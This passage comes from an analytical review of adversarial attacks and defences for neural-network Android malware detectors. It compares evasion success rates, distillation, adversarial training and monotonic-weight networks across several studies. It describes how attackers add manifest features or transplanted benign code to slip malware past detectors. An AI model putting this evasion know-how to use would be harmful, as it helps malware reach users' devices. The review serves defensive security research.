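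All the retraining and distillation results come from networks with two layers of 200 units. Grosse and colleagues chose this design partly because it resisted the attack comparatively well. Resistance varied widely among the undefended networks, so a defence that helped this design might not help another.

The greedy search misses some ways to disguise an app, so a defence can lower the misclassification rate just by making the search less effective, even if a better search could still disguise as many apps as before. Only a stronger attack on the hardened networks would show whether this happened.

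Each defence was tested only with a budget of 20 additions. In the worked example for retraining, the attack needed four additions before retraining and seven afterwards, so the defence would appear completely successful for that app with a budget of five and have no visible effect with a budget of ten. Plotting the MR against the budget would distinguish a defence that stops the attack from one that only makes the attacker add a few more lines to the manifest. The average distortion is a partial substitute, and for distillation it rose by only about one feature at ratio 0.4.

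### The claims and the data

Grosse and colleagues conclude in both versions that retraining consistently reduced the misclassification rate (MR) "across architectures", but they retrained only one architecture. In the conference version, they also repeat the claim that a higher malware ratio generally lowers the MR, but they cover only the 200-by-200 design, whose MR rose from 63.08% at a ratio of 0.3 to 69.35% at 0.5.

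They also rank the defences in an order that the MRs don't support. In the conference version they favour retraining over distillation, whose improvement they call "often negligible", yet distillation's best gain was four times as large as retraining's. They may have preferred retraining because distillation made the network a worse detector. That is a good reason to be wary of distillation, but without false positive rates for the retrained networks, we can't tell whether retraining harmed detection less.

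The conference version acknowledges two limits that the preprint does not. Adversarial training helps only against the styles of alteration used in training, and the defences are "non-adaptive", meaning an attacker who knows which defence is in place may be able to evade it. The study tests neither point, since it uses one attack throughout. Given these limits, the results show at most that a network became somewhat harder to fool with the same search that supplied its training examples.

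Readers who know the study only through later summaries may not see these limits. Li (2024), in *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity*, cites the fall from 73% to 67% as evidence that adversarial training was the more effective defence, and says that distillation only slightly reduced the MR. A few sentences earlier, Li gives the undefended MR as 63% to 69%, but does not mention that 73% is outside that range or that 67% is inside it.

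Li also describes the preprint and the conference version in consecutive paragraphs as if they were separate studies, although both report the same experiments. Li repeats the preprint's headline figures of about 98% accuracy, 7% false negatives and 3.3% false positives. Those can't all be true of one network on this dataset, because a 3.3% false positive rate alone limits accuracy to 96.8%.

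## What later tests of the same design found

Several researchers have since rebuilt the two-layer network, or one much like it, and attacked it again. Their tests cover the attack, distillation and adversarial training. Two also tested a defence that Grosse and colleagues did not try, a network in which adding features can never lower the malware score. None repeated the retraining experiment, which used one extra batch, so their results are only indirect evidence about it.

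### The attack on rebuilt networks

Kouzemtchenko's rebuilt network made fewer mistakes on unaltered apps than the original, but it was much easier to fool. At a malware ratio of 0.3, the attack had a misclassification rate (MR) of 96.7%, compared with 63.08% for the original, although the two networks had the same layers, dropout and batch size. Part of the gap may come from the rebuilt network's lower false alarm rate. It flagged only 0.21% of benign apps, compared with 1.29% for the original, and a network that seldom calls an app malicious should be easier to push towards "benign". Kouzemtchenko also doesn't say how many features the attack could add, so a higher limit may have contributed. The result confirms that the design is vulnerable, but it weakens the case for retraining, because a six-point gain is hard to interpret when two versions of the same undefended network differ by 34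 points.

A smaller feature list gave the opposite result. Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, cut DREBIN to 500 features with a statistical test of how strongly each feature is linked to the class. They trained a network with four hidden layers of 300, 250, 200 and 128 units and held out a quarter of the apps for testing. After Grosse and colleagues' attack added up to 25 features per app, the network classified 32.8% of the malware as benign. That figure includes the 5.6% that the network missed before the attack, so the attack disguised about 29% of the malware the network had detected.

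Podschwadt and Takabi suggest that the short list gave the attack fewer features to choose from. The attack's average of only 1.89 changed features fits this explanation. If every failed attempt had used all 25 additions, the average over all apps would have been above 16, so either the average covers only successes or the attack soon ran out of features with a positive slope. Grosse and colleagues found that shorter lists mostly made their networks easier to fool, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to settle whether the short list was the cause.

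Three of the other attacks help explain why the original one works. When the program added randomly chosen features instead of the ones with the steepest slopes, only 6.0% of the malware passed as benign, barely more than without an attack, so the choice of features matters a great deal. An attack that only removed features typical of malware reached 25.4%, and one that alternated between adding and removing reached 27.0%. Neither did better than adding alone, so the ban on removing features probably did not limit the attack on this network.

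Their 32.8% is a rough figure because their tables give different false negative rates (FNRs) for the undefended network on DREBIN: 10% where they describe the network, 1% beside the results of Grosse and colleagues' attack, 5% beside the results of other attacks, and 5.6% in the summary. The FNR after the attack is 19%, although it should match the 32.8% if both count all missed malware. They may have trained several networks and reported them as one.

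Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested the design on much newer apps. Their network, which they call DeepDrebin, has the same layers, dropout and batch size, but uses only the 10,000 most informative features. The dataset has 224,965 apps from Google's store, dated 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. They trained the network on apps from 2021, then updated it every month with 400 newly labeled apps, choosing those the network was least sure about. The results cover July 2022 to December 2024, and the network was always tested on apps newer than those it had learned from.

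Their attackers add pieces of code taken from benign apps, up to 100 per malicious app, from a stock of 33,280. Each piece brings its own features, including API calls, which the 2016 attack could not add. Herzog and colleagues applied the known effect of each piece to the feature vector and did not rebuild the apps. Five attackers chose the pieces in different ways:

| Attacker | What it knows | How it chooses code | Detected malware that evaded DeepDrebin |
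|---|---|---|---|
| Blind random | nothing about the detector | at random | 49.5% |
| Informed random | the feature list | at random, among pieces that change something the detector reads | 76.8% |
| AdvDroidZero | the feature list and the detector's score | guided search, with its own manifest edits | 30.2% |
| EvadeDroid | the feature list and the detector's score | at random, keeping a piece only if the score falls | 99.4% |
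| APG | the whole model | the piece that lowers the score most | 100% |

APG is the closest to the 2016 attack, since it also takes the most helpful step available each time. Its 100% success rate is not comparable with the original 63%, because adding 100 pieces of code can change far more than adding 20 manifest lines. The random attackers are more informative because the blind one disguised about half of the detected malware without using any gradient.

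Herzog and colleagues also trained every network five times from different random starts. For DeepDrebin, the standard deviation of the attack success rate was between 0 and 3.4 points, depending on the attacker. That is less than the seven-point gap between the original study's two figures for the undefended network, but averaging over 30 months probably smooths out some of the variation.

### Distillation tried again

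Kouzemtchenko's distilled networks looked excellent at first:

| Malware ratio | Distilled | MR | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | no | 96.7% | 6.29% | 0.21% |
| 0.3 | yes | 3.4% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | yes | 5.2% | 5.8% | 0.70% |
| 0.5 | yes | 6.8% | 4.3% | 1.05% |

The attack almost stopped working, and the networks detected unaltered malware as well as before. Grosse and colleagues had found that accuracy fell sharply at distillation temperatures above 10, but these networks still classified well at 66 and 100.

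Kouzemtchenko then altered apps until they fooled the ordinary network and tested the same apps on a network distilled at a temperature of 100. The distilled network misclassified 95.3% of them. Carlini and Wagner had fooled distilled image networks in much the same way. Distillation had stopped the attack from finding useful features, but those features still fooled the distilled network when the attacker found them using another network.

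Rounding could explain this result. The slopes can round to zero once the logit gap exceeds roughly 87. If distillation at a temperature of 100 makes the gaps 100 times as large, a gap of 87 corresponds to a gap of 0.87 in the ordinary network, or a malware probability of only 0.70. The attack would then stop before its first addition on most detected malware. At a temperature of 10, rounding would protect only the apps that the ordinary network is nearly certain are malware, which would fit the smaller drop that Grosse and colleagues measured. Kouzemtchenko doesn't report how many slopes were zero and ran the transfer test at a temperature of 100, so the test weakens the original result but doesn't prove that rounding caused it.

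The original study left open whether distillation was a net gain once its extra misses are counted, and the same table helps answer this. Kouzemtchenko lists rounded figures that appear to be for Grosse and colleagues' distilled networks, probably read from their plots. At ratio 0.4, the MR is 37% and the FNR is 14%, so the distilled network would have caught 0.86 × 0.63, or 54%, of all malware under attack, compared with 33% for the undefended one. But the listed false positive rate (FPR) is 2%, which would put the network's accuracy at 97.5%. Grosse and colleagues gave 93% to 95%, so at least one of these figures must be inaccurate.

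Podschwadt and Takabi got a worse result from distillation at a temperature of 10. Their distilled DREBIN network was useless even without an attack, with a reported false positive rate (FPR) of 1.0, meaning that it flagged every benign app as malware. They wrote that this made evasion attacks "superfluous", which would make more sense if the network had instead called all the malware benign. That failure is also more likely when only 4.3% of the apps are malicious. They suspect that the class imbalance, the feature selection or both caused the problem. Grosse and colleagues and Kouzemtchenko had fixed the share of malware in each batch at 30% or more, but Podschwadt and Takabi describe no such correction.

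They therefore compared defences on a second dataset, which records the permissions of 398 apps, half of them malicious. Grosse and colleagues' attack succeeded every time on this dataset, both before and after distillation. Four other attacks succeeded more often against the distilled network, with the largest rise from 11.7% to 100%. These tests support Grosse and colleagues' doubts about distillation, and together with the transfer test they suggest that its best results overstated the protection it gave.

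### Adversarial training with more and better examples

Podschwadt and Takabi rated adversarial training the best of their four defences. Instead of adding one batch at the end, they used the min-max objective and generated altered apps throughout training. Their method moves all the features along the gradient in several small steps and then rounds each to 0 or 1. These were the shares of malware that evaded the network:

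| Attack on the trained network | No defence | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| The attack used in training | 100% | 7.8% |
| Grosse and colleagues' attack | 100% | 27.5% |
| Removing malware features only | 100% | 100% |
| MalGAN, a network trained to produce altered apps | 77.1% | 62.5% |

According to its caption, their table covers all their networks, but every figure in the "no defence" column matches their attack results for the small permission dataset. They give no figures for adversarial training on DREBIN. Most of the percentages fit a test set of 51 malicious apps, so the 27.5% would be 14 apps, with a standard error of about six points. The fall from 100% is far too large to be chance, but it comes from a small dataset that contains only permissions.

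The network resisted the attack used in its training much better than it resisted Grosse and colleagues' attack, although both add features. Its resistance did not improve against an attack that only removes features, which was not used in training. The share of unaltered malware that the network missed fell from 11.7% to 2.7%, but Podschwadt and Takabi don't give the false positive rate after adversarial training, so the network may simply have become more likely to classify any app as malicious.

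Because a 2025 competition limited false alarms, its results show more clearly how much of the gain is real. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the rules and results. Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, with nine benign apps for each malicious one. The organisers tested them on 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022. Each app had up to 1,461,078 DREBIN-type features. Entries that flagged more than 1% of the benign apps did not qualify. The organisers then attacked the remaining entries by altering up to 25, 50 and 100 features per app, and the detection rate at 100 decided the winner. The attacker knew the features and could see the detector's score for any number of trial apps, but could not see its weights.

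No adversarially trained network entered on its own. The winner, DeepTrust, combined two such networks, and Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues also tested these two networks separately. In a separate comparison they trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, with and without altered apps. All the figures below come from the competition's test, and all except the FPR are the share of malware detected:

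| Detector | FPR | Unaltered | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DREBIN detector | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Two-layer network, ordinary training | 0.38% | 75.4% | 15.3% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Same network, up to 75 changes in training | 1.06% | 81.4% | 31.4% | 17.3% | 10.0% |
| Same network, up to 100 changes in training | 1.56% | 84.2% | 37.7% | 17.6% | 9.6% |
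| DeepTrust's weakly trained part | 0.44% | 75.5% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepTrust's strongly trained part | 1.70% | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% |
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |

The training method reuses each batch for several passes in a row. Each pass computes the gradient once and uses it to update both the weights and the alterations. For the 75-change network, the program made two passes per batch and altered the features with the steepest gradients. Against 25 changes, this raised the share of malware that the network detected from 15.3% to 31.4%.

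False alarms also rose, from 19 of the 5,000 benign apps to 53, and to 78 with up to 100 changes in training. Neither network would have qualified for the competition. DeepTrust's weakly trained part used the same settings, two passes and up to 75 changes, on a network of a different shape. Its FPR stayed at 0.44%, and it resisted the attack no better than the ordinary network did. The difference in shape makes the comparison imperfect, but it suggests that much of the gain comes from flagging more apps of every kind. A fairer test would adjust each network's threshold until all had the same FPR. Grosse and colleagues gave no FPR for their retrained networks, so false alarms could have risen substantially there too.

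The gain also shrank as the attacker's budget grew. The network trained with up to 75 changes was 16 points ahead of the ordinary one at 25 changes but only about five points ahead at 100. In the worked example of retraining, the defence likewise made the attacker add more features but did not stop the attack. Too much adversarial training also did harm. With ten passes per batch and up to 75 or 100 changes, some networks detected less than half of the unaltered malware. Grosse and colleagues also found that training on too many altered apps did harm, though in their case the network became easier to fool.

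DeepTrust detected more malware than either of its parts at 50 and 100 changes while staying under the 1% limit. It runs the strongly trained network first and accepts the result if the malware score is at least 0.78. Otherwise it runs the weakly trained network and a program that looks for unusual apps, and falls back on the first network if neither flags the app. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues think the attacker has trouble following the score because it keeps coming from a different network. That would make the search harder without necessarily making the app harder to disguise, much as distillation did. The competition used a standard attack on every entry, so an attacker who planned for the switching might do better.

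One experiment by Herzog and colleagues comes close to adversarial retraining, although they do not describe any detector they tested as adversarially retrained. From January 2022, the attacker altered every malicious app with APG, and the altered apps replaced the originals in the pool used for monthly updates. DeepDrebin therefore kept learning from altered malware, as Grosse and colleagues had recommended but not tried. Among malicious apps that it detected before alteration, the share that evaded it afterward fell from 100% to 55.4%. The share was 49.5% in a variant where the attacker pushed each app further past the decision boundary to keep it from being picked for labeling.

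In the first version of this test, DeepDrebin's F1 score was only 17.4% under attack, compared with 37.5% without an attack. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 100%. Repeated retraining helped a good deal against a very strong attack, but the network still lost more than half of its F1. The updates included only apps that the network was unsure about, whereas regular adversarial training would use many more.

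How well adversarial training works also depends on the attack used to generate the training examples. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) built an attack that learns by trial and error which pieces of benign code to transplant. When they trained a detector on malware altered by a version of this attack with full access to the model, neither that version nor APG succeeded more than 17% of the time. When they trained on APG's examples instead, the detector was more than five times as vulnerable to the *REPLICANT* attack. The protection also weakened when the attacker could make kinds of changes not used in training. This supports Grosse and colleagues' 2017 concession, which they did not test, that adversarial training helps only against the kinds of changes it includes.

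McFadden and colleagues found that updating a hardened detector with newly labeled apps restored its accuracy on recent malware but gradually reduced its resistance to attack. They achieved both only by changing the update procedure to preserve robustness.

### A malware score that can't fall

The remaining defence restricts the network's weights so that adding a feature can never lower the malware score, regardless of which altered apps the network was trained on. Kouzemtchenko applied it to Grosse and colleagues' network by requiring every weight to be zero or positive and giving the network one output, the malware score, instead of two.

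The reason it works takes only a few steps. Let $x$ be the original app and $x'$ the same app with features added, so that every position in $x'$ is at least as large as in $x$. If all the weights in a layer $W$ are zero or positive, then

$$Wx + b \le Wx' + b \quad\text{and so}\quad \max(0, Wx+b) \le \max(0, Wx'+b)$$

The constants $b$ can be negative because they are the same for both apps. No first-layer output falls, so no second-layer input falls, and the same holds for each later layer up to the final score. The single output matters because, with separate benign and malicious logits, a feature could still raise the benign one more than the other, even if every weight were positive.

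The features that closed the gap in the worked example of the attack can't exist in such a network, so the attack stops before its first addition. The proof covers every possible set of additions, so a smarter search would fail too. The other defences were tested only against particular attacks, and a better attack might still have beaten them.

The restriction also prevents the network from treating any feature as evidence that an app is harmless. A messaging app and a text-message scam may both ask for permission to send messages, but the messaging app may also have screens for reading conversations. An ordinary network can learn that the permission is suspicious only when those screens are absent. The restricted network can distinguish the two apps only by something that the scam has and the messaging app lacks.

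On DREBIN, the restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. After 30 epochs, the restricted network had an MR of 0%, an FNR of 6.29% and an FPR of 0.75%. The unrestricted network had the same FNR and an FPR of 0.21%, so false alarms across the whole dataset would rise from about 260 to about 930. That is still fewer than the roughly 1,590 from Grosse and colleagues' undefended network. The identical FNRs may be a coincidence. The rates that Kouzemtchenko gives to two decimals are consistent with a test on a tenth of the malware (556 apps), where 6.29% is 35 apps and each app changes the FNR by 0.18 points.

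Kouzemtchenko also tried penalising negative weights instead of banning them, to recover some accuracy. The best such network was worse on every measure, with an MR of 18.86%, an FNR of 11.15% and an FPR of 1.71%. One possible reason is that a small negative weight, which incurs little penalty, can have a large effect if a later layer multiplies it by a large positive one. Penalising the values passed between layers did not help much.

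Herzog and colleagues found a much larger loss in detection performance on newer apps. None of the five attackers evaded their DeepDrebin+, the same network with every weight zero or positive, but F1 without an attack fell from 37.5% to 13.1%. Restricting only the last layer gave an F1 of only 17.5%, and APG still disguised all the detected malware because features could cancel each other out in the earlier layers.

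Performance may have dropped so much more than on DREBIN because Herzog and colleagues tested on apps from later years than the training data and used 10,000 features instead of 545,333. The smaller feature set particularly hurts a restricted network. If a harmless app contains every feature of a malicious one, such a network must give the harmless app a malware score at least as high. By their count, this problem affects 32% of the malware with 10,000 features, 14% with 100,000 and 3% with no limit. Raising the number of features to 100,000 increased DeepDrebin+'s F1 to 16.7%, recovering only a little of the loss.

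They traced the rest of the problem to the sums in the first layer, where benign features can cancel malicious ones. In DeepDrebin, the units that raise the malware score were active in 28% of apps before the APG attack and 13% after, while those that lower it went from 18% to 29%. Requiring positive weights prevents this cancellation, but then many weak signals can add up to a strong one, and large harmless apps begin to look suspicious.

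Their own detector, MalSets, uses max pooling, which takes the largest value instead of the sum. A text encoder turns each feature's name into a list of numbers, and a small network converts those into 200 values. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps only the highest value across the app's features. If a malicious feature gives 5 in some position and two benign ones give 1 and 2, the result is 5, and adding more benign features cannot lower it. Only the final layer then needs positive weights, so the small network's weights can be unconstrained. Because the encoder works from feature names, MalSets can also use features that did not exist when it was trained.

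None of the five attackers evaded MalSets, and its F1 without an attack was 38.4%, slightly above DeepDrebin's. The same design with an unrestricted final layer reached 48.1%, but APG evaded that version 96.5% of the time. The guarantee covers only added features. An attacker who can remove or disguise malicious features, as in the removal attacks that Podschwadt and Takabi ran, could still lower an app's score. Herzog and colleagues did not test such attacks, or attempts to corrupt the training data by planting malicious features in harmless apps.
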